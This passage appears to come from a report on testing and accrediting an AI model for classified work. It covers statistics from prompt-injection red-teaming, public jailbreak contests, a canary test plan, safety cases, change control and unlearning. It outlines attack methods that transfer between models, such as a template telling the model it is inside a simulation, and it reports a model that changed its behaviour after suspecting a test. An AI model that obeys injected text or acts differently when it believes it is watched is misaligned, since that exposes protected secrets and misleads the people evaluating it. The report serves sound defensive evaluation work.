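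CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times on five kinds of malicious task, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so much of the outcome must depend on the task rather than on luck. Sending one document 25 times therefore provides much less evidence than sending 25 different ones, and an accreditor should ask how many distinct scenarios a large number of trials covered.

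A newer experiment shows how badly the rule of three can mislead. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 cooperating AI agents searched for injections in 100 scenarios, sharing notes and a ranking of the best attempts. When three older Gemini models played the attacker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 queries per scenario. From those failures, up to 45,000 in a row, the rule would put the success rate below 0.007%. When Gemini 4 Argon itself played the attacker, it broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320.

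The attackers' goals in that experiment were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to test whether a model obeys planted instructions, separately from whether it recognizes harm. The test is relevant to the invented agency because saving a summary to a shared folder also looks harmless. Google's other defenses were switched off, so the figures are for the model alone. The three models with downloadable weights, which the agency might run on its own hardware, did far worse, each resisting in only one scenario out of 100.

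No formula replaces the rule of three here, but a test report can state what the attackers had. A useful claim would be that testers with 320 queries per scenario, the model's weights, its standing instructions and a named attacking model got a canary out in none of 300 scenarios. The official can then compare that effort with what a foreign intelligence service could spend. Three conditions make the claim worth something:

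- The testers know the defenses. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual assumption in security that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and they don't count a defense as strong if a day on a cluster of processors breaks it. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, letting a weaker attacker read the defender's reasoning was enough to break Gemini 4 Argon in 8 scenarios, where it had broken none before.
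- The attacks are new in each round, because developers train models on the old ones.
- The testers have a record. Kaur calculates that if a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. A team that breaks everything, or nothing, provides no evidence either way.

### The large public exercises

Since 2025, the security company Gray Swan has run public contests in which people win prizes for making AI agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Dziemian and colleagues later ran a smaller one that also required attackers to hide what they had done. In early 2026, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval ran a third exercise, publishing his AI assistant's email address and inviting strangers to extract a secret from the assistant.

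| Exercise | Attackers | Models | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 13 | 272,000 | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Email challenge, 2026 | About 2,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0 |

The low percentages understate the danger. In the spring 2025 contest, attackers got every model to commit every type of forbidden behavior. When the organizers replayed the best attacks, most models violated nearly all the policies within ten queries. Attacks hidden in documents succeeded much more often than attacks typed into the chat, causing a confidentiality breach 29.8% of the time compared with 7.8%. These figures are the organizers' category averages, which are higher than the raw share of attempts that succeeded.

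Attacks also transfer between models. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50% of attacks from spring 2025 worked on other models. In the later contest, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen model never worked on Opus. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who can't reach the agency's network can therefore practice on a strong public model and send the attacks that work to the agency's model.

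The agency's testers can do the same. Gray Swan gave the complete attack data to the British and American government institutes, and *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that CAISI will use the data to improve its own measurements. An accreditor should ask CAISI for the attacks that beat the strongest models and use them to develop new ones. The original attacks become less useful over time, though. Kurakin and colleagues report that by fall 2026 they succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

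Averages also hide the scenarios where attackers usually win. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) pitted attacking programs against defending ones, with made-up secrets as the targets. In a baseline run of 50 battles per scenario on a small open model, attackers won over 70% of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and never won in three.

### A test plan for the invented agency

The agency can turn these lessons into seven tests for a single shared assistant. Separate installations for insiders and outsiders should pass most of them easily, and a failure would reveal an undocumented connection between them.

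| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries in training data | 200 from the compartment, 19,800 that no system has seen | The model's highest-scoring canary is not one of the 200 | A clean model fails by chance only 1% of the time |
| Canaries in documents | 54,000 questions from outsiders' accounts | No canary in any context | Limits leaks to about one a day |
| Permission code | All 3.6 million forbidden pairs of analyst and document | No document released | Software can try every case |
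| Pairs of users | 3,000 pairs of sessions | No canary reaches the outsider | Catches faults that strike once in 1,000 pairs |
| Tools without the model | Every tool with every forbidden destination | Nothing gets out | Holds even if an attacker controls the model |
| Injection with the model | 50 scenarios on each of six routes, 320 tries each | No canary leaves the compartment | Limits success to 1% of scenarios for attackers of that strength |
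| Cache timing | 2,600 questions an insider has just asked, 2,600 that nobody has | Average difference below 5 milliseconds | One reply then reveals almost nothing |

The testers first write 200 false compartment documents. Each contains a random ten-digit code, which software can find by exact search, and an invented event, such as a ship unloading at a pier, which can be recognized even when paraphrased. They delete the documents before analysts start work, so that nobody reports an invented event as real.

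**Training data.** This test looks for signs that the compartment's documents, which should never reach fine-tuning, did. Software computes the probability that the tuned model gives each of the 200 codes in those documents and each of 19,800 codes from similar documents that the testers kept off every system. Cooper and colleagues recommend this matched comparison. If the model trained on none of the 20,000 codes, each is equally likely to score highest, so the probability that one of the 200 does is 200/20,000, or 1%.

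That controls false alarms, but the test could also be too weak to notice anything. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no events. So the testers plant another 200 codes in plain Secret documents that the model does train on, and require at least half of them to outscore all 19,800. If the test can detect half of the planted codes, and ten compartment codes slipped into training, it would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times. It could still miss a single stray document, so the agency should also inspect the training data directly by comparing the list of training files with the compartment's register.

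The testers use outsiders' accounts to ask 270 questions about each of 200 false documents, and search the context that the software builds for canaries. They don't need to judge the model's answer, because a canary in the context is already a failure. If each question takes ten seconds and 20 run at once, the test takes under eight hours. The test is weaker against faults that depend on the document rather than the question, because 200 documents can rule out only faults that affect more than 1.5% of documents.

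Checking a sample of documents can miss wrong tags. If someone read 3,000 of the 98,000 plain Secret documents and found no compartment material, up to 98 mislabeled ones could remain. The agency should therefore have software compare all 98,000 with the compartment's register and have people read only the documents that mention the compartment's subjects.

To check whether one user's answers leak to another, testers ask about a canary from an insider's account, then ask the same question from an outsider's account a moment later. The answer cache, the conversation memory or a mixed-up session could each expose the insider's answer to the outsider. The test counts only if the insider received the canary, because otherwise a search that finds nothing for anyone would pass. In some tests, the outsider's account should be one that has just lost its membership of the compartment.

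The testers replace the language model with a short program that requests every forbidden action, such as emailing an outsider or writing to a shared folder. This is the most valuable injection test because its results don't depend on how cleverly the testers word their attacks.

In injection tests with the model, testers attack the real model through captured email, reports that outsiders can edit, uploaded files, tool results, saved conversations and file names. They should also record how often the model obeyed the injected instructions but the software around it stopped the leak. These cases count as passes, but a large number of them means that the deployment relies on the software alone to prevent leaks.

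**Timing.** The number of measurements depends on how much reply times vary. To detect a difference of $\delta$ when they vary by a standard deviation of $\sigma$, with 95% power, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx 26\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

measurements. For 5 milliseconds against a spread of 50, that is 2,600. The testers need a fresh question each time, because the first request puts the question in the cache. An attacker has the same problem and gets only one useful measurement per guess, which a spread of 50 milliseconds would drown. As a check on the method, two accounts with the same label should show a clear gap.

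### How tests mislead

Some models behave differently when they suspect a test. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, reports that after about 500 hostile emails his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, noted in its memory that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise". It also began skipping emails as obvious attacks, and he had to restart it several times. By the time 4,000 emails had arrived, the trials were far from independent, so the rule of three doesn't apply. It is still encouraging that no attack succeeded, since the assistant's defense was about 15 lines of instructions. Willison (2026) thinks that training has made these attacks much harder, but still wouldn't use such an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage.

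The agency can reduce the problem by mixing a few test documents a day, written in the style of real captured mail, into ordinary work. Tests of the context, the permission code or the tools avoid the problem entirely, because their results don't depend on whether the model suspects a test.

Automated judges cause a different error. A judge is usually another language model that decides whether each answer leaked. If it recognizes only a share $s$ of the leaks, a clean run supports a limit of $3/(ns)$ instead of $3/n$, so a judge that misses half the leaks doubles the limit. Testers can measure $s$ by writing 300 paraphrased leaks and having the judge grade them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) puts a confidence bound on the share of attacks missed, using examples kept apart from those used to improve the judge. If the judge missed 15 of 300, the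 true share could be nearly 8%, which barely changes the limit. The larger risk is that the testers' paraphrases are easier to recognize than the model's.

In their contest, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check what the agent did and a language model to score its final reply. They based the passing score on experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on their own data. In the spring 2025 contest, an attacker who thought the automated judge had missed a success could appeal to a human expert. Nobody appeals in an agency's internal test, so a person admitted to the compartment should read a random sample of the answers the judge cleared.

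The tested model may also differ from the one in service. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker for 150 queries in 3 of 100 scenarios, and its successor, 3.7 Flash, did so in 31. Settings can also affect the results. Dziemian and colleagues mostly switched off the models' extended reasoning, and when they replayed attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. The test report should therefore include a digital fingerprint of the weights, the settings, the standing instructions and the surrounding software, so that anyone can check whether the running system matches.

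Much of the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. AI companies helped pay for both Gray Swan contests, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among Dziemian's co-authors. Google employees tested Google's model in Kurakin's study. Kaur works for a company that sells security testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection, the model's developer, is co-sponsoring a contest in which the model is a target. These interests don't make the findings false, and Google's staff published an unflattering result about their company's best model. But a vendor can choose which results to publish and which scenarios to leave out, so the agency should pay its own testers, choose the scenarios, and keep every transcript, including those of failed attacks.

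### What older methods could prove

Testing alone can't demonstrate leak rates as low as a compartment needs. Outsiders ask 4.5 million questions in a working year, so showing that fewer than one a year leaks would take 13.5 million trials without a leak. Kaur concludes that evidence about failures this rare has to come from something other than benchmarks. Security engineers reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software decades ago.

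The Defense Department's 1985 criteria, known as the Orange Book, defined the grades from C2 to A1. A system's grade depended partly on its features and partly on how closely evaluators could examine it. Every grade required testing, but the higher grades relied on knowing why the system would behave correctly. Government evaluators did the work, which kept vendors from paying for their own evaluations but made the process slow.

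Under the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book, the vendor states its security claims and pays a licensed laboratory to check them, and a national authority issues the certificate. The seven assurance levels measure how thoroughly evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. Windows 2000 reached level 4 in 2002, and Microsoft kept issuing security fixes for it for years. Even so, the certificate named a precise version, configuration and list of claims, and many test reports on language models lack all three.

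A language model could not get far in either scheme, partly because of its size but more basically because nobody can write the specification. A proof needs an exact statement of what the program must never do, and "never reveal the compartment's secrets in any wording" isn't exact enough.

The small programs around the model can meet that standard. The best-known precedent is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of code do what their specification says, after roughly 20 person-years of work on the proof. A later proof covered the flow of information between programs, though not leaks through timing. The assistant's security code could be much shorter, and each part has a requirement that fits in a sentence:

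- The permission check never passes a compartment document to a session without the compartment's label.
- The label calculation never produces a label below that of any input.
- The cache never returns an entry to a session with a different label.
- The tool gate never sends a value to someone outside its list of readers.
- The guard passes only messages that it has rebuilt from fields in the permitted range.

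The search database is far too large to prove correct. The agency can let the database filter passages during the search and put a short, proved permission check between the database and the model, so that a fault in the database can't put a compartment passage into an outsider's context. Testing all four combinations of two kinds of analyst and two kinds of document proves the check correct, provided that its code uses nothing else in its decision.

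Each of these proofs assumes that the documents carry the right tags, that the login service has identified the user, and that the hardware works as its manufacturer describes.

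## Making the decision and keeping it valid

When the testers finish, the authorizing official has to decide whether to approve the deployment, using a file that may run to thousands of pages. The most useful part is a table that lists each way a secret could leak, what the agency claims about it, the reasons to believe that claim, and what could still go wrong.

### The package

Suppose the invented agency chose the safer design and built two installations on its own hardware, a general assistant for all 2,000 analysts and an insiders' assistant for the 200 members of compartment K. Both run the same model, which the agency tuned only on plain Secret documents, and both passed the tests.

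| Leak | Claim | Safeguard | Evidence | Residual risk | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from weights | The model never trained on a compartment document | Software compares training files with the compartment's register | The highest-scoring of 20,000 canaries is not one of the compartment's 200 | One stray document could escape both checks | Repeat both checks before installing newly tuned weights |
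| Retrieval | No compartment passage enters an outsider's context | Separate index, with a short permission check in front | 54,000 questions without a canary; software refused all 3.6 million forbidden pairs | Compartment facts in documents that nobody registered | Compare the collection with the register monthly |
| Caches and memory | No saved text passes from insiders to outsiders | Separate servers | 3,000 pairs of sessions and 5,200 timed questions, all clean | Insiders can time one another's questions | No shared cache without a new decision |
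| Prompt injection | The insiders' assistant can't write where outsiders can read | Limits on its network account | Testers tried every tool with every forbidden destination | Hostile text can distort a summary | Retest after a new kind of attack |
| Labels on answers | No insider's answer leaves the compartment without review | Automatic stamp, then a human reviewer | Trial with answers whose correct marks the testers knew | Reviewers miss some secrets; outsiders can combine harmless documents | A second reviewer; nightly comparison of outsiders' answers with K |
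| Logs | Only members of K can open the insiders' logs | Separate log server | The access list matches the roster | 15 administrators had to join K | Compare the two lists weekly |

Machines enforce five of these claims, but the claim about labels depends on a person and is the weakest in the file. Under the rates assumed earlier, insiders want to share 100 answers a day, about 30 of which contain compartment information, and a reviewer misses 1% of those. At that rate, about 75 answers containing compartment information get out in a working year. A second reviewer would read only the 63 or so answers that the first one cleared each day, which takes a little over five hours. If the second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's, the yearly figure would fall below one. The mistakes won't be fully independent, since both reviewers will find the same subtle paraphrases hard to catch,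 but adding a second reviewer still removes more risk for the money than any other condition in the table.

### Approval, conditions or refusal

The official can approve the general assistant with the routine conditions in the table. Its main residual risk is that outsiders will piece together a secret from documents they are already allowed to read, though the agency might notice this through the nightly comparison.

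The official should approve the insiders' assistant if the agency accepts the second reviewer. Without one, the official could approve it only for use inside the compartment and would have to forbid insiders to share its answers. The official should refuse a single shared assistant that relied on instructions to the model to keep K's text from outsiders, because no test could show that the model will follow those instructions.

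One new fact can change the answer for one assistant and leave the other untouched.

| New fact | General assistant | Insiders' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A compartment document was among the training files | Refuse; the weights now belong in K | Approve, since everyone who uses it belongs to K |
| One canary turned up in an outsider's context | Refuse until someone finds the cause | No change |
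| The insiders' network account can save to a shared folder | No change | Refuse |
| Two of the 15 administrators never joined K | No change | Refuse until they join or lose access |
| A vendor can replace the model without notice | Approve only if the contract fixes the version | The same |

Refusing to authorize a deployment also creates a security risk. One official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home. That is one person's estimate, but staff who believe something similar will be tempted to describe their work to an unauthorized tool. An official who refuses should therefore state what change would reverse the decision.

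The approval also needs an end date. According to Carroll, an authorization can last up to three years, but few programs satisfy enough controls for an official to accept the risk for that long, and a program with one year of funding may get only one year. One year is sensible for the invented agency.

### Claim, argument, evidence

The table has a gap between its evidence and its claims, because it never explains why the one supports the other. Engineers in dangerous industries fill that gap with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. The same format can cover security, and then usually goes by the name "assurance case". For the retrieval row it would look like this:

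- Claim: no compartment passage enters an outsider's context.
- Argument: outsiders' searches run on an index that holds only documents tagged plain Secret, and the permission check refuses anything tagged K that gets in anyway. A compartment passage can therefore reach an outsider only if its tag is wrong.
- Evidence: the 54,000 questions, the 3.6 million refused pairs, and the comparison of all 98,000 documents with the compartment's register.

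Writing out the argument exposes a weakness in the evidence. If the testers tagged the canary documents by hand, the 54,000 clean results are not evidence that the indexing job tags the other documents correctly. The canaries have to go through the same job as real documents.

The strongest objections to safety cases come from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, described the failings of the aircraft's safety case in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturers, who took four years. The engineers who maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during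 a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave's explanation was that people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to succeed. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate the equipment help write them. He also endorsed two safety engineers' advice that a case should claim that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. He still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

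Feakins and colleagues find a related fault in the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched. In many of them, the argument for release is that testers found nothing wrong with the model. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout the design, and test flights only confirm those decisions. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development, and that his complaint really applies to cases written at the end.

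Security adds a difficulty that the safety of pipes and pumps doesn't have, because an attacker looks for the weakest branch of the argument. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, with practical obstacles to moving from one to the other. An accreditor can compensate by paying someone to write the opposing case and look for a false step in each argument.

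An overly long safety case is also a danger. One for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). Six pages of argument, with the evidence in an appendix, should be enough for the invented agency's six claims. An analyst and a log administrator should read the drafts, because they know how people actually use the system.

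### When a vendor and a cloud host control parts of it

If the agency rented a government cloud region and a vendor's model, three organizations would each control part of the system.

| Who | What they control | What their existing approvals cover | What those approvals leave unassessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Weights, misuse filters, release dates | The vendor's own tests, with its own data and settings | The model's behavior with the agency's documents, tools and instructions |
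| Cloud host | Servers, caches, administrators | The hosting environment, up to Secret | Separation between two groups inside one customer |
| Agency | Documents, tags, accounts, reviewers | Nothing until the official signs | How all the parts behave together |

The host's row is the easiest to misread. The host's assessors check that one customer can't read another customer's data, but the insiders and outsiders all belong to the same customer, so a cache that mixed their answers could still pass.

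According to Carroll, a common misconception is that a cloud approval, an approved software list or another program's authorization covers a new mission. In Carroll's hypothetical example, a program manager has to copy the cloud service's assessment reports into the file by hand, and the copies don't change when the service is reassessed. Every inherited item should therefore include the date of the assessment and the software version assessed.

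The authorizing official still accepts the risk for the whole system, including parts the agency can't inspect. A contract can't undo a leak, but it can require the vendor to give notice before any change, provide access to logs and a list of administrators, and help with moving to another supplier. If the vendor won't provide evidence for a claim that it prevents a leak, the official should treat that leak as uncontrolled.

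### What reopens the decision

Agencies are supposed to report "significant" changes to the official, but Carroll found that nobody defines the word precisely. In Carroll's example, a manager can either install an update and ask forgiveness later, or hold it for months while users go without the fix. The authorization letter can mostly resolve this dilemma by listing the changes and the tests each one requires.

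| Change | Results it invalidates | What to do before use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All results that depend on the model's behavior | Repeat the injection tests and the training-data canary test |
| New fine-tuning | The same, plus the comparison of training files | Repeat the comparison, then both tests |
| New tool | The list of places where text can go | Try the tool with every forbidden destination; attack the model through its results |
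| New document source | The accuracy of tags and trust labels | Send canaries through the new feed; compare every document with the register |
| Changed standing instructions | Injection results | Check the text for secrets; rerun a sample of the attacks |
| Newly published attack | The claim about how strong an attacker the system resists | Try it on the running system within days |

The table describes an event-driven version of what NIST calls ongoing authorization. The policy that Rise8 reproduces defines ongoing authorization as follow-on risk decisions that can be time-driven or event-driven. The invented agency also needs time-driven decisions, because a gradual rise in wrong tags triggers no event.

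Cloud providers sort their changes differently. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), they check first whether a change moves them to another certification class, then whether it is routine and recurring, and then whether it is transformative. Any other change is adaptive. Only a change of class requires a new assessment. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* describes an adaptive change as one that adjusts existing components. Under FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, the draft that led to these rules, providers could make adaptive changes freely but had to consult agencies before making transformative ones.

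A new model version could fall into either group. The provider may see it as an adjustment to an existing component, but for the agency it replaces the part that the injection tests examined. The agency should write its own definition into the contract.

### Updating often, and changing supplier

How often an agency can update depends mainly on how long a retest takes. The injection test in the plan makes 96,000 attempts. At a minute per attempt, with 20 running at once, it takes 80 hours to run. If people then spent two days reading transcripts, the agency could clear a new version in about a week and stay nearly current with a vendor that released one every month. If each version waited four months for an official's approval, analysts would always be using a model about four releases old, and older models tend to resist injection less well.

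Reaccrediting a new model version takes little work because the strongest safeguards lie outside the model. A new version doesn't change the permission check, the limits on the network account, or the separation of the servers, so their test results remain valid. An agency that relied on the model to keep secrets would have to repeat all its security tests with each monthly update.

Under continuous authorization, the official approves a way of testing and installing changes, including the pass marks, and the team may install whatever passes. This works well for new versions of a tested model, but a new compartment, a tool that can send messages, or a new supplier should still need the official's signature. Carroll warns that claims of an "ATO in a day" nearly always come from programs that had already paid for the automation and built a relationship with their official.

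In 2026 the Pentagon had to change suppliers on its classified networks quickly. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services. In March the department's chief AI officer said that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A judge had ruled against the Pentagon in one case over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported a ruling in the Pentagon's favor in late September.

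The handover finished about a month late. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's reporting, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

Accounts differ on when the department stopped using Claude. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the work on Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir, had moved "months ago". But hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) cites the BBC's sources, including former service members and contractors, as saying Claude was still in active use for data analysis a week before the October announcement. Both could be true if the BBC's sources meant other systems.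 If every system recorded which model wrote each answer, the department could settle the question with one search.

The invented agency can prepare for a forced change by keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready. This doubles the model-dependent tests, to about 160 machine-hours per round, without adding to the other tests. It also lets analysts choose between models. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

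### Monitoring

Agencies have had to monitor systems continuously since 2014, but Carroll reports that this remains one of the least consistently performed parts of the process. Officials often review a system again only when its authorization is about to expire. FedRAMP states that agencies must still do their own continuous monitoring even when a system has a commercial certificate.

For each answer, the software should record the account, the session's label, the identifiers of the retrieved passages, every tool call and its destination, any refusal by a check, and a fingerprint of the weights and standing instructions. An investigator can reconstruct most incidents from these fields without reading the questions and answers, whose text belongs in a separate store with fewer readers. The passage identifiers logged for insiders are also sensitive, because they show which reports the compartment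 is working on, so both parts of the insiders' log should stay inside K.

The network's security operations center needs some of this information, but not a login. Carroll describes disputes in which such centers ask for administrative access to applications they don't understand and could accidentally take offline. The insiders' installation can send the center a short code, such as "forbidden destination", and a member of K can look into the details.

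The number of alarms matters as much as the signals. The two assistants answer about 20,000 questions a day. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 200 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, these would take 50 hours to review, more than six people can do in a working day. One person can review about 24 a day, so with one reviewer the detector can wrongly flag no more than 0.12% of questions. Even then, if one real attack arrives each working week and the detector catches 90% of them, there will be about 133 false alarms for each attack it catches, and most people stop looking carefully long before they have reviewed that many.

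The agency should therefore give priority to events that almost never happen innocently:

- A canary appears in an outsider's context.
- The software blocks a tool call to a forbidden destination.
- The running weights or instructions don't match the fingerprint in the authorization.
- Someone who has left the compartment opens an insider session.
- One account asks several hundred questions in an hour.

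A statistical detector can still rank the rest of the traffic for a person to sample when time allows. About once a month, the testers should set off a real alarm without warning, because nobody can tell from a month without alarms whether they work.

### Cleaning up a spill

Suppose the nightly indexing job copies a misfiled Top Secret report into the general collection at 2 a.m., and an analyst notices at 3 p.m. The log shows where the copies went but also needs cleaning, so the order of the cleanup matters.

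1. Block the report from searches and pause every job that copies data, including backups, the feed to the insiders' installation and any fine-tuning. Nobody should paste the text into an email to ask whether it is really Top Secret.
2. Search the log for the report's passage identifiers. Suppose this turns up 40 answers to 25 analysts.
3. Delete the file from the collection, its backups and the tools' temporary folders.
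4. Rebuild both indexes without the report, then destroy the old index files, which may still hold its embeddings. At 1,000 passages a second, the general index of about 2 million takes some 33 minutes.
5. Empty the answer cache and the conversation memory, and restart the model servers to clear half-finished calculations. Delete the 40 answers, and also any later answers in the same conversations, because the model had the earlier ones in its context.
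6. Copy the affected log entries to a Top Secret system for the investigators, then remove them from the log, the monitoring feed and their backups.
7. Speak to the 25 analysts and collect any printouts or notes.
8. Search every store for a distinctive phrase from the report to confirm that nothing remains.

Step 6 conflicts with good logging practice. Engineers often build logs that nobody can alter, so that intruders can't erase evidence of what they did. After a spill, such a log would hold Top Secret text until the agency destroyed the log or moved the whole server to a higher network. The agency can avoid this by encrypting each day's text with its own key. Two people acting together can then destroy that day's key, and the log will record that they did. The agency loses the rest of that day's text unless it first re-encrypts the clean entries with another key.

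### When the spill reaches the weights

The case is harder if nobody notices the report for months and the agency tunes the model on the collection in the meantime. The weights are then Top Secret. An administrator can't find the report in them, so they might turn to machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data.

Exact unlearning would produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for large language models. The practical methods are approximate, and recent tests suggest that they mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used several methods to unlearn a set of news articles from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them. They prompted the model with each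 article's opening and scored how closely it continued the real text. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the articles and measured again. The model scored 56.3 before unlearning.

| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after 75 steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, which penalizes the original text | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning | 0.0 | 41.3 |
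| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| PARS, the researchers' own method | 0.9 | 26.8 |

An official who saw only the middle column would think that three of the four methods had worked. The knowledge also leaked without any fine-tuning. Across 64 random answers, which a patient user could collect from a chat window, the unlearned models had leakage scores between 80.6 and 93.2, against 96.4 for the untouched model.

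Reisizadeh and colleagues explain how a model can keep a fact that it no longer states. In its last step, the model multiplies its internal state $R$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, which gives a score for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the fact shifts $R$ by some amount $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, and unlearning has changed $W$ so that $Wv$ is the same number $\lambda$ for every token. Then

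$$\text{softmax}(W(R + \alpha v) + b) = \text{softmax}(WR + b + \alpha\lambda\mathbf{1}) = \text{softmax}(WR + b)$$

because softmax ignores a constant added to every score. The output doesn't change with $\alpha$, but the internal state still contains it. To check for this in practice, the researchers trained small programs to read the model's internal layers. Asked in what year a certain stag party took place, one unlearned model answered 2004, while the program recovered the correct answer, 2005, from a layer near the end.

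The fine-tuning test is useful even though an attacker who already has all the secret text doesn't need the model, because 75 steps on part of the articles brought back text from the whole set. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that related or entirely unrelated text also revives the knowledge, though more slowly. The attack takes little data or training. The standard version in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 documents and at most 500 steps. The attacker does need a copy of the weights, so this evidence matters most if someone steals the file or the agency moves it to a lower network.

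Better unlearning methods are appearing. PARS reduced the recovered score by about a third compared with SAM. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better resistance from changing parts of the model's internal representations that earlier methods had left alone. Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, but they describe it as exceptionally hard to achieve. These results don't support lowering the label on the weights.

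The invented agency has a clean public base model, so it can delete the tuned weights and repeat the tuning without the report. Xu and colleagues call retraining a large model prohibitively costly, which is true of a model built from scratch, but the agency only has to repeat the tuning. If each document has about 8,000 tokens, three passes over 98,000 documents come to roughly 2.4 billion tokens, and a server that trains on 10,000 tokens a second would finish in under three days.

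The agency can retrain faster by splitting the training data into parts and saving the model after each one, an older idea that the unlearning survey describes. If it tunes on ten batches in turn and the report was in the eighth, it can go back to the version saved after the seventh and repeat only the last three without the report, in about 20 hours. Everything saved after the report went in, including backups and the copy on each server, stays Top Secret until someone destroys it. The analysts can use the untuned base model in the meantime. They lose some accuracy on ship nicknames for a few days, which is a much smaller problem than asking an official to accept that the model has forgotten the report.
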